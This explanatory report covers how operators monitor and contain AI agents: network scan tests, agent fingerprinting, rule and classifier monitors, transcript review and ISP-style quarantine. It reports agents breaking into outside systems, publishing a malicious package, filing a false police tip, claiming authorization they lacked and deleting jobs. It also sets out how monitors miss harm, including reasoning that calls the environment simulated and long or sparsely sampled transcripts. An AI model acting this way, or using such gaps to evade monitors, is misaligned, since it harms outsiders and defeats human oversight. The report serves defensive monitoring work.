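A research agent that meets many dead links is less of a problem for the original test than it might seem. Most dead links still lead to a working server, which replies that the page doesn't exist. The test counts this as a success because the server accepted the connection. Only a link to a server that has disappeared counts as a failure. If a share f of the agent's new destinations fail, and the failures are independent, the chance that one round of the test ends in an alarm is

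f⁴ ÷ (f⁴ + (1 − f)⁴)

The chance of a false alarm in a single test is 0.4% if a fifth of the destinations fail, 3.3% if three in ten fail, and 50% if half fail. The risk adds up when the operator keeps restarting the test. If three in ten destinations fail, an agent has about an even chance of causing a false alarm by the time it has tried 190 new sites.

The measured results show the same weakness. Of the 33 normal hosts that the test wrongly flagged at the Berkeley laboratory, 29 were web crawlers and proxies, the closest equivalents to research agents in that data. Jung and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for such hosts. Raising the upper bound from 99 to 9,999 would require failures to outnumber successes by seven instead of four. If three in ten destinations fail, this would cut the chance of a false alarm from 3.3% to about 0.3% per round, but the test would need at least three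 more contacts to catch a real scanner.

Agents can also split a scan so that none of them tries more than three addresses. The original test would miss this because it treats each source separately. An operator can run an extra test on the combined traffic of all agents working on a task, though other agents' successful connections could hide a small scan.

### Telling agents from people and scripts

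An operator knows which agents it has started, but its employees may start others without permission. The websites that agents visit also need ways to recognize them.

Encrypted traffic can reveal which agent someone is using. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, a method that an eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider could use to identify the agent. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, AgentPrint's F1 score is 0.866. An F1 score combines the share of cases a method finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

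Determining whether an agent is doing harm is harder. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 methods that use the size, timing and direction of packets. All 13 were over 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but a method that called every run harmless would also have scored 90%, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. Four caught nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the runs in which agents wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox, because that traffic looked like ordinary programming.

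One of the better methods caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two harmless ones. At the same rates, an operator with 100,000 runs, 100 of them malicious, would catch 85 malicious runs and get over 1,000 false alarms. An operator might do better by using destination addresses, which Li and colleagues hid from the methods.

Websites have more information about their visitors. The table shows how accurately two studies identified which agent, scripted tool or person was visiting. The studies used different visitors and tests, so small differences between the columns mean little.

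| What the site examines | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and network | 59.6% | Not tested separately |
| Encryption settings | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Request headers | Not tested separately | 82.0% |
| Browser characteristics | 93.1% | Not tested |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movements | Not tested | 100% |
| Everything together | 99.3% | 100% |

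*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that cloud agents were easier to identify than agents on a user's own computer, which share the user's IP address and often the same browser. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were barely distinguishable by their encryption settings and headers, but easy to tell apart by their behavior on the page.

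*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students and also found that behavior was the best way to tell agents from people, with an F1 score of 0.999. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, and one left less than two milliseconds between keystrokes. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected only one of the seven agents.

These near-perfect scores come from tests on controlled websites with agents included in the classifiers' training data, so new versions may be harder to identify. Identifying an agent also doesn't establish whether it is buying a train ticket or harassing someone. The agent's behavior on the page is the best evidence, but it is available only to the website, not to a network that carries the encrypted traffic.

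### Harm that network logs miss

The false tip to the Philadelphia police would have left little trace in network logs beyond a DNS lookup, a connection and a small upload. An alert for new destinations might have flagged it, but a browsing agent would trigger that alert constantly.

Many sites can share one address, so a flow record may not show which site an agent visited. The operator's own machines may also share an address. Livingood and colleagues give the example of a business with 500 users behind one public address. If a complaint includes only the shared address and a time, the operator needs its own records to work out which agent was responsible.

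Some traffic never crosses the operator's network. Fayolle and colleagues received visits from Skyvern, a commercial cloud agent, through 34 networks because it uses proxies on home internet connections. A company that rents such an agent can log only its own connection to the service. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an application hosted at Modal, OpenAI's flow records could have shown the connection to Modal but not the attack launched from it. If a partner runs the agents, as some of Anthropic's partners do in evaluations, the partner has the network logs. Before a run starts, the operator can require live access to those logs. Without that access, it may have to rely on the record of the model's tool calls.

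## Monitoring the actions agents take

A network log may show only that an agent sent a few kilobytes to a police website. The agent's tool calls include the text it sent, and the rest of the transcript shows whether it had any evidence for what it wrote. Even small operators can now monitor these records automatically, which can stop many harmful actions before they happen. The number stopped depends on the kind of harm and on how much information the monitor has about the task.

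### Rules, policy engines and models

The simplest monitor is a rule that checks the name and arguments of a tool call, such as "refuse any call that publishes a package". Rules run almost instantly and cost next to nothing. But they check a command's form, not its purpose, as the blogger finisky points out in *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*. A command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script sorts a list or floods a website with traffic.

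People also write rules too broadly. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules covered every Python or JavaScript program, so in practice they allowed almost anything.

A rule that checks one call at a time has no memory either. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give the example of an agent that may upload a status report to a public site but must not reveal the company's inventory:

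1. The agent uploads the report, which is fine.
2. It copies the inventory into the report file. Nothing has left the machine, so this is fine too.
3. It uploads the report again with exactly the same command as before, which would leak the inventory.

A rule that checks only the command has to treat both uploads alike. Tether is a stateful policy engine, which means it tracks what has happened so far. It labels each file as public or sensitive, and the label moves with the data. Copying sensitive data into the report makes the report sensitive, so Tether refuses the second upload.

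Tether runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds its outgoing traffic at a local proxy. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether keeps the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. Tether can't always determine which data a program used, so it counts everything the program read. If a script reads the sensitive inventory and then writes a report, Tether treats the report as sensitive even if the script copied nothing from the inventory.

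Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two sets of coding tasks, with a total of 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones. Among the runs it could fully trace, it blocked every attack and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. Tether can't follow data through a database or a background program, although it can block all access to them. It also can't recognize an attack that breaks no rule about where data may go. An operator could adapt it to outbound harm by labeling any password the agent finds and refusing to send it anywhere. This would have hindered several of the 2026 intrusions, but labeling data would not stop a false police tip.

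That requires a monitor that understands the text. A classifier quickly assesses an action, while a reviewing model reads a longer record and reasons before deciding. The table compares these monitors with rules and Tether, and its last three rows use measurements from Anthropic.

| Monitor | What it reads | Delay and cost | Harm missed in tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules over tool calls | Tool name and arguments | Negligible | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |
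| Stateful policy engine (Tether) | The command's effects and the history of the data | A trial run of each command | None of the attacks it could trace | 2.3% to 5.0% of harmless runs |
| Fast classifier | User's messages and agent's tool calls | One very short model response per action | 6.6% of dangerous actions | 8.5% of actions |
| Fast classifier, then a reasoning check | The same | A longer response for flagged actions only | 17% of dangerous actions | 0.4% of actions |
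| Reviewing model, after the fact | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results | No delay to the agent; often reads only a sample | 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the test | Flags about 1% of traffic, most of it presumably harmless |

The false-alarm rates use different units. If an agent takes 100 actions in a run and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about a third of harmless runs will include at least one wrong block. Tether did much better when measured per run, though on different tasks.

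### Blocking an action before it runs

The two classifier rows describe auto mode, a feature of Claude Code that has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles a tool call:

1. Reading files, searching them and editing files inside the project need no check.
2. Almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans toward blocking.
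3. If the filter objects, the same model considers the same input again, this time reasoning before it answers.
4. If it still objects, the agent gets a refusal with the reason and may try another approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous action, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions.

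The 0.4% figure comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The 17% is much less certain because the test had only 52 real dangerous actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

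Human approval stopped fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did in a test by Anthropic. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of the permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Still, users of the real product approve 97% of requests, so many probably don't read them.

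Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios where the user's permission was ambiguous. Many of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check. The two results are compatible because the testers in Anthropic's study faced an obviously dangerous command. Auto mode is good at recognizing danger but much worse at deciding whether someone has agreed to it.

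### Reviewing actions afterwards

A monitor that works after the fact can read the whole transcript, including the consequences of each action, and can take as long as it needs, but the harm may already be done. Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for less than an hour, so a nightly review would have found it too late to protect the systems that installed it. However, the runs behind Anthropic's four intrusions lasted 10 hours or more, and an hourly review could have stopped most of them early.

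Anthropic's April 2026 risk update describes how the company reviews the agents its staff use. One model reads samples of their prompts and actions, and a second stage discards 95% of what the first flags. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. In a small test, staff added five transcripts of deliberate misbehavior to a day's traffic, and the second stage kept four of them.

In tests, the reviewing model caught every artificial transcript of dangerous or scheming behavior, but only five of seven real ones that staff had picked out as reckless or a security risk. It caught almost none of the attacks that used an outside tester's best method of evading it. It also missed many more attacks in long transcripts. On a hard set of 20 attacks, it caught 87% when it read the attack alone, 63% when 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless material came before the attack, and 32%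 when another 200,000 came after. Anthropic runs the monitor many times during a long transcript, so the 32% figure is probably too low for actual use.

Checking only a sample of actions can also miss harmful ones. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of the company's report, Anthropic checked 25% of consequential tool calls from its common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other traffic with signs of tool use. The researcher adds that the summer's cyber incidents were all in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

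The effect of sampling depends on how many steps the harm takes. Opus 4.7 spent about 150 actions attacking the real company in the run that Anthropic studied most closely. Suppose the monitor samples a share s of actions independently and flags half of the harmful ones it reads:

chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − 0.5s)¹⁵⁰

At a sampling rate (s) of 25%, the monitor is almost certain to flag the attack. At 0.2%, the chance is about 14%. For a false tip that takes one tool call, the chances at those rates are 12.5% and 0.1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find long break-ins but a poor way to find single harmful messages. An operator with a limited budget should check every action that sends something to an outsider and sample the rest.

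### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for past intrusions, relying on agents to get results quickly. The search missed the batch that contained the fourth intrusion, so a better classifier would not have found it.

For the second search, Anthropic deliberately included far more transcripts than it expected to need, about 481 million. They covered all the work of its dangerous-capability testing team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of agents started by other agents. The first stage checked only for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review.

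The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but weak check. If detections were independent, a search that detects only half of such intrusions would still find all four one time in 16. The four incidents also came from the same partner's exercises and had the same cause, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of harm.

The simple first stage made the search much cheaper by flagging only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. If the average transcript had 50,000 tokens and a model could read a million tokens for $1, reading all of them would cost about $24 million, compared with $460,000 for the flagged ones. These prices and lengths are illustrative, but the saving of about 98% follows from the share flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company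 knows about them, and that finding out is expensive. An operator can therefore avoid both the expense and the duty to report by not searching.

### Which monitors would have caught the intrusions

Anthropic also ran its existing monitors on transcripts of the first three incidents to see what they would have done. It tested auto mode, the cyber classifiers that come with its public models, and part of the system that reviews its staff's agents.

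| Monitor | Mythos 5 (malicious package) | Opus 4.7 (company with the same name) | Research model (scan and break-in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have ended the session | Would have ended the session | Would have ended the session |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
| Review after the fact | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the run only because the model described the harm |

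The cyber classifiers did best, but they would have blocked the legitimate exercise too, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber tests. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking task. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, the classifiers still flagged over 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet.

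Auto mode may have done poorly on the research model for the opposite reason. Anthropic had told the classifier not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise, and this attack looked unusually like one. The effect of a block also depends on the agent. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

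The review after the fact would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor had access to the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor classified its actions as permissible. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

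Ignoring reasoning can cause a monitor to miss harm. In the research model's case, only the reasoning revealed the harm, and the monitor flagged none of the instructions, tool calls or results. An operator would do better to run the review twice, with and without the reasoning, and look at any action that either version flags. Reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI has found its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

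In August 2026 Anthropic deployed a new classifier in its internal cyber tests. It looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it, and unexpected internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is stricter than letting the agent try again, as auto mode does, and it suits agents that usually respond to obstacles by looking for a way around them. Before August, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

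Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. The monitors came after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new ones. They are also made for agents that shouldn't be online at all, so they may miss a false report submitted by an agent that has permission to browse.

### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose an operator's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

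true alerts = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are true. At two minutes each, reading them all takes about 34 hours a day, which is more than four people's working time. After a few days, the reviewers will expect every alert to be false.

A second stage can discard most of the false alerts. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the 1,000 false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first stage's, about 8 true alerts and 50 false ones remain, which one person can read in two hours. But if half of the false alerts come from something both stages misclassify, such as a harmless script that resembles an attack, the second stage keeps all 500 of those and 5% of the other 500, leaving 525 false alerts.

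Auto mode's reasoning check uses the same input as its fast filter but discards about 95% of the filter's false alarms, so much of the filter's error must come from deciding too quickly. The check also lets through some of the harm that the filter had caught, and harm that the filter missed never reaches it. At a million actions a day, the measured rates would mean about 4,000 wrong blocks. In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry once after a wrong block, but no operator could have staff review that many.

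A second stage can also discard true alerts because it has a different purpose. Anthropic's review system flagged two incidents in which an early Mythos model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher through the system because the second stage screened for catastrophic risks. It would probably also have discarded an alert about a rude email to a stranger.

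Running two monitors on every action can reduce misses. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, though the operator gets about twice as many false alarms. If the same misleading explanations cause both to miss the same actions, 10% still get through. Monitors therefore complement each other best when they check different evidence, for example when one reads the tool calls and the other reads the network log.

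Counting flags over a whole run also reduces false alerts. Suppose the million actions are divided into 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, and a person is alerted only when a run has at least three flags. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.1% of actions, fewer than two harmless runs a day would trigger an alert, compared with 1,000 false alerts a day if every flag did. The real number would be higher because false alarms aren't independent. An agent that repeats a suspicious-looking command gets a flag each time. This rule also can't catch harm that takes a single action, so actions that could cause such harm need their own alerts or a person's approval beforehand.

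### What the monitor needs to know

A monitor can't tell from a command alone whether an agent is breaking into its assigned target in a hacking exercise or into a stranger's machine, which would be a crime. Anthropic now asks the partners who test its unreleased models to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, and to run those monitors on the model's thinking, actions and network activity while it works. If a run goes outside the scope, the monitor should alert a person and stop the run.

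Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had missed. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of those changes.

The user's agreement isn't enough when an agent's actions could harm outsiders. An employee can authorize an agent to delete the company's files but not a supplier's. The supplier's consent is usually missing from the transcript, and an agent may assume it. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 attack and asked the model whether it had authorization, it answered yes in 75% of cases. When the researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A monitor could require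 answers to these follow-up questions before it lets an agent use a password or change something on an outside system.

Agents also respond somewhat to signs that the owner refuses access. In Anthropic's reruns, a banner stating that access was not permitted cut how often Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site from about 69% to 23%, and the remaining engagement was mostly read-only. An explicit prohibition in the user's instructions cut the rate to zero. If an agent's tool call returns such a banner, a monitor should treat it as a refusal from the owner. Auto mode's classifier can't do this because it doesn't receive tool results, so the check has to happen elsewhere, such as in the proxy.

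For the agent that reports bugs to a supplier, the operator could give the monitor a short record like this:

- **Systems:** the supplier's project on tickets.example.com.
- **Actions:** create tickets and comment on the agent's own tickets.
- **Permission:** the supplier's support contract, until it expires.
- **Evidence:** every ticket must describe a test that the agent ran, with its output.

A simple rule can enforce the first two lines. The last line lets a reviewing model catch a false bug report by looking for the test in the transcript. A similar requirement for reports to the police would have exposed the Philadelphia tip, since the agent was only carrying out a sample task.

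Agents that delegate work need the same record at every level. When one agent starts another, the first agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so anything it asks for looks authorized. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison, and checks the second agent's actions again when it returns its results.

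### Monitors that stop working

A monitor that has failed may look just like one with nothing to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case. According to ai.rud.is, the filters were off for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. In another case, an Anthropic employee's agent started other agents that the monitoring system did not cover, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm that.

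Operators can check that a monitor still works by regularly sending a known bad action through it, in a harmless form, and confirming that the alert reaches a person. A sudden drop in alerts is also suspicious. If a monitor normally flags 1% of traffic, a day without any flags probably means it is broken.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organization GovAI, argues that outsiders can't judge the monitoring at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the companies publish. A high detection rate in the first stage means little if later stages discard what it flags. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had independently noticed, but employees may notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of realistic test attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that reviewers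 escalate, and how long the process takes. An operator needs these four numbers too, and can get most of them by inserting test cases.

### Cost, privacy and small operators

Checking every action with a model can cost more than the action itself, as finisky notes. The two-stage design avoids most of that cost. By finisky's account, the fast filter in Claude Code may write up to 64 tokens and the reasoning check up to 4,096. If 8.5% of actions go on to the reasoning check, the average is at most

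64 + 0.085 × 4,096 ≈ 412 tokens

or a tenth of what it would be if every action got the full check. The model also has to read the session so far, but the reasoning check can reuse almost all of the reading that the filter has done. Anthropic calls the overhead small and stopped charging for it on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

A small company could therefore start with a monitor that comes with its agent software and add its own rules. Auto mode lets organizations define actions that the classifier must never approve, even if a user asks. The built-in rules focus on leaks, destructive commands and shared systems, so an operator that wants to protect strangers should add rules about publishing software, contacting the authorities and writing to new recipients. Larger customers add more checks. For example, Gusto, a payroll company, sends its agents' calls to outside tools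 through a proxy that inspects them before auto mode does, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

The number of false alarms is also manageable at a small scale. An operator whose agents make 2,000 checked calls a day would get about eight false alarms a day at auto mode's rate, which would take 15 minutes to read. But if 10 actions in a million are harmful, the agents will take a harmful action only about once every 50 days, after some 400 false alarms. Anthropic's testers stopped noticing danger much sooner than that, so the test cases help keep the reviewer alert as well as check the monitor.

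Monitoring also raises privacy problems, which are harder to solve with money. Transcripts can contain customers' confidential data, employees' messages and passwords. After an intrusion they also contain the victim's data, as the Opus 4.7 transcripts did once the model had downloaded user records. If an outside company runs the reviewing model, it receives all of this data. Operators can remove much of this data by leaving out tool results, as auto mode's classifier does. Operators with stricter obligations can run a downloaded model on their own machines.

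Organizations face a dilemma over how long to keep the records. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none. The company's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. It had caught several cases this way where someone used a customer's stolen account or key against that customer. Customers in regulated industries may not accept the change.

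Thirty days would also be too short for a search like Anthropic's, which turned up an intrusion about seven months old. A sensible compromise is to delete most full transcripts after a month but keep a shorter record for a year, listing the outside addresses each agent contacted, the times and the types of action. The first stage of Anthropic's large search needed little more than addresses. Web addresses can contain personal data, so the operator should remove everything after the site's name. The shorter record wouldn't show exactly what an agent did, but it would still show which outsiders the agent had contacted and when.

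## How internet providers notify and quarantine infected customers

An alarm about an agent is useful only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff dismissed one in June 2026. Internet providers have faced similar decisions about customers whose computers were infected with bots. They developed a procedure for responding to alarms, and researchers have tested parts of it, including in a randomized trial.

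### From notice to refusal

In RFC 6561, Livingood and colleagues recommend that a provider detect the infection, notify the customer, help with the repair, check whether it worked, and take further steps if the customer fails or refuses to act. To know whom to notify, the provider needs records of which customer had which IP address at what time. It should keep these records only as long as it needs them to match an infection to a customer.

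There are several ways to notify the customer. Any of them can fail, so Livingood and colleagues recommend using more than one.

| Channel | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Common and simple | May go unread, and an intruder with access to the account can delete it |
| Phone call | Suits urgent cases | Expensive, and customers may take it for a sales call |
| Letter | Needs no working computer | Slow and expensive |
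| Instant message | Cheap and easy to automate | Looks like spam, and many customers don't use the service |
| Text message | People usually read it | Has little room for instructions |
| Notice in the web browser | Doesn't interrupt other services | Reaches only devices with a browser in use |
| Walled garden | Hard to ignore, and can cut the bot off from its controller | Can interrupt legitimate activity |

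A walled garden is a restricted connection that confines the customer to certain sites or services. A strict one blocks nearly everything except a list of permitted sites, such as those with repair tools. A leaky one allows everything the provider doesn't consider malicious and shows the notice occasionally, for example on one in five web requests. The strict version may cut off an internet phone call, while the leaky version may let the bot do more damage before the customer opens a browser and sees the notice.

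The provider then guides the customer through the repair. The customer should back up files, install updates and find the infected device, with professional help if necessary. If the customer wants to report a crime, the repair should wait until the police have collected the evidence.

Providers can't easily confirm a repair, because several devices may share one address and are hard to inspect remotely. A provider can require proof of the repair before releasing customers from the walled garden, or let them leave when they choose. Either way, it may need to check that the request to leave comes from the customer rather than the bot. If a customer repeatedly fails to act, the provider can escalate, up to closing the account. Livingood and colleagues regard this as a business decision and give no technical advice on it.

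### Infection rates at similar providers

*The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) uses data from a spam trap to examine how much providers could do about botnets. The trap was an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever used for legitimate mail. About 138 million IP addresses connected to it between 2005 and 2008. Bots sent most spam at the time, so each address probably had at least one infected machine behind it.

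Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses, and 50 providers for over half. A government or industry group could therefore tackle much of the problem by working with a few dozen companies. Some providers had at least a hundred times as many infected machines as others of similar size. Even within the United States or Germany, the difference was at least tenfold, so national laws can't fully explain it. The same 28 providers were among the 50 with the most infected machines per customer in all four years.

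These differences suggest that a provider's own choices have a large effect, although customers may also differ between providers. The counts are imperfect because one machine can use several addresses over time, and because some providers block the port that bots use to send mail directly, which hides infections from the trap. The researchers checked their main results against the volume of spam to limit these errors.

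Providers that contacted infected customers may still have reached very few of them. Van Eeten and colleagues describe a provider with over four million customers that contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, contacting all 40,000 would have taken more than three years, even without any new infections.

### Trials of quarantine

In *Let Me Out!*, Çetin, Altena and colleagues (2018) followed 1,208 customers of a European provider that used a strict walled garden with 41 permitted sites, including antivirus tools, webmail and online banking. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form, but only twice in 30 days. After that, they had to ask the provider's staff. The provider released anyone still in quarantine after 30 days.

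After their first quarantine, 73% of customers stayed free of the infection for at least 30 days. The rate was 71% among those who released themselves and 75% among those whom staff released, so self-release seems to have done little harm. After a second quarantine, the rates were further apart, at 48% and 63%. Some customers may have learned to release themselves without fixing anything, but those quarantined again may also have had less technical skill or infections that were harder to remove.

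That study had no control group, so it can't show how many customers would have been clean anyway. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial on Mirai, malware that takes over devices such as cameras and video recorders, with 123 customers assigned to three groups. Infected devices don't always show up in the data, so the researchers monitored customers for 21 days after the trial and counted anyone who reappeared as still infected.

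| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine raised the share of clean customers by 18 percentage points, but the groups were small, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. Email had no detectable effect. In interviews, only 8 of 16 customers from the email group remembered the message, while all 18 from the trial's quarantine group remembered their notice.

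Many customers got rid of Mirai without being notified, probably because it usually disappears when a device restarts. But restarting doesn't fix the weak password that let Mirai in. When Çetin and colleagues restarted infected devices in a laboratory and reconnected them to the internet, most were reinfected within an hour, and a router was reinfected in under two minutes on average. Yet only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial reappeared in the data over the next five months. The researchers could not explain why reinfection was so rare.

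Customers often misunderstood the problem. About three in ten in the trial's quarantine group said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. In the 2018 study, one customer disconnected a camera when the infected device was a video recorder, and was quarantined again.

Quarantine also seems to work for devices that are vulnerable but not infected. *Tell me you fixed it* studied 1,688 customers with servers that attackers could use to flood other people's machines. Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, even though they could have released themselves without fixing it.

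### National programs and voluntary codes

Several countries tried to get all their providers to help clean infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tested whether such efforts sped up the removal of Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008. Defenders took over the domains the worm used to contact its controllers, and the attackers later abandoned it. Computers that were still infected kept contacting those domains, which let the researchers track infections in 62 countries from 2009 to 2014.

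Once infections had peaked in a country, they fell by a roughly constant percentage each week:

infections t weeks after the peak = peak × e^(−γt)

The median weekly decay rate, γ, was 0.009, so infections fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) = 37% a year. Countries with national anti-botnet programs did no better than the others (p = 0.54). Only a few countries had such programs, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

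Australia's voluntary code, the iCode, asked providers to notify infected customers. Çetin and colleagues report that when a US standards agency considered using it as a model, the SANS Institute (a security training organization) and others objected that it had not significantly improved cleanup. Asghari and colleagues also found no visible effect of the code on the Conficker worm.

In Germany, the internet industry association eco opened an advisory center in 2010 with some government funding. The center had providers notify customers and offered free removal tools and a call center. It reported many visitors and a fall in malware, but those reports don't show how much of the fall it caused. Staff told Asghari and colleagues that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the center opened. Japan's Cyber Clean Center and its successor, ACTIVE, had no visible effect on Conficker.

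The US Federal Communications Commission published a code that asked providers to contact infected customers. The study did not count the United States among the countries with an active program, so its result can't be used to judge the code. Two North American providers told the researchers that they had notified customers about Conficker under their own policies. Both had relatively low infection peaks but complained that some customers ignored repeated notices.

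Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Asghari and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, since 6% to 15% of the addresses in a more dangerous botnet also appeared in the Conficker data, depending on how they were compared. Another likely reason is that the programs relied mainly on notices. The Netherlands may be an exception. Its largest providers said they quarantined some infected customers, and the share of Dutch Conficker infections in consumer providers' networks fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013. The share barely changed in most other countries with programs.

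Some evidence is more favorable to government action. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010) reports that the spam-trap research found government efforts seemed to reduce infection rates. Van Eeten and colleagues themselves call the evidence limited.

In the Conficker data, a country's level of technological development and its use of unlicensed software together explained 78% of the variation in peak infections per vulnerable user. People with unlicensed software often turn off automatic updates, so those updates may have done more to limit infections than notices did. This supports building the pause into agent software instead of relying on a message to a busy employee.

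### A pause-and-repair procedure for agents

The following procedure adapts these steps to agents. It is untested, but the 2026 incidents show why each step is needed.

1. Pause the agent and block outgoing connections from its machine, except those needed for the investigation.
2. Revoke the agent's passwords and keys.
3. Save the transcript, the network logs and a copy of the machine.
4. Find and pause other agents that may have the same problem.
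5. Undo the effects on outsiders where possible.
6. Fix the cause, and test the fix before restarting.

Pausing the agent software prevents new tool calls, but a script the agent has already started may keep running, so the network block is essential. It should work like a strict walled garden. If the agent has left programs on someone else's machine, as OpenAI's agents did at Modal, the operator also has to contact whoever runs that machine.

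Revoking access includes ending logged-in sessions, since changing a password may not close them. Revoking one agent's access is easier if each agent has its own keys, because revoking a shared key stops every agent that uses it. The operator can't revoke a password that the agent took from a stranger, so the operator has to warn the password's owner.

The operator should save the evidence before it cleans or deletes anything. Agents often run in temporary containers, and deleting a container can destroy the scripts and files that show what happened. The saved evidence may contain victims' data, so only the investigators should have access to it.

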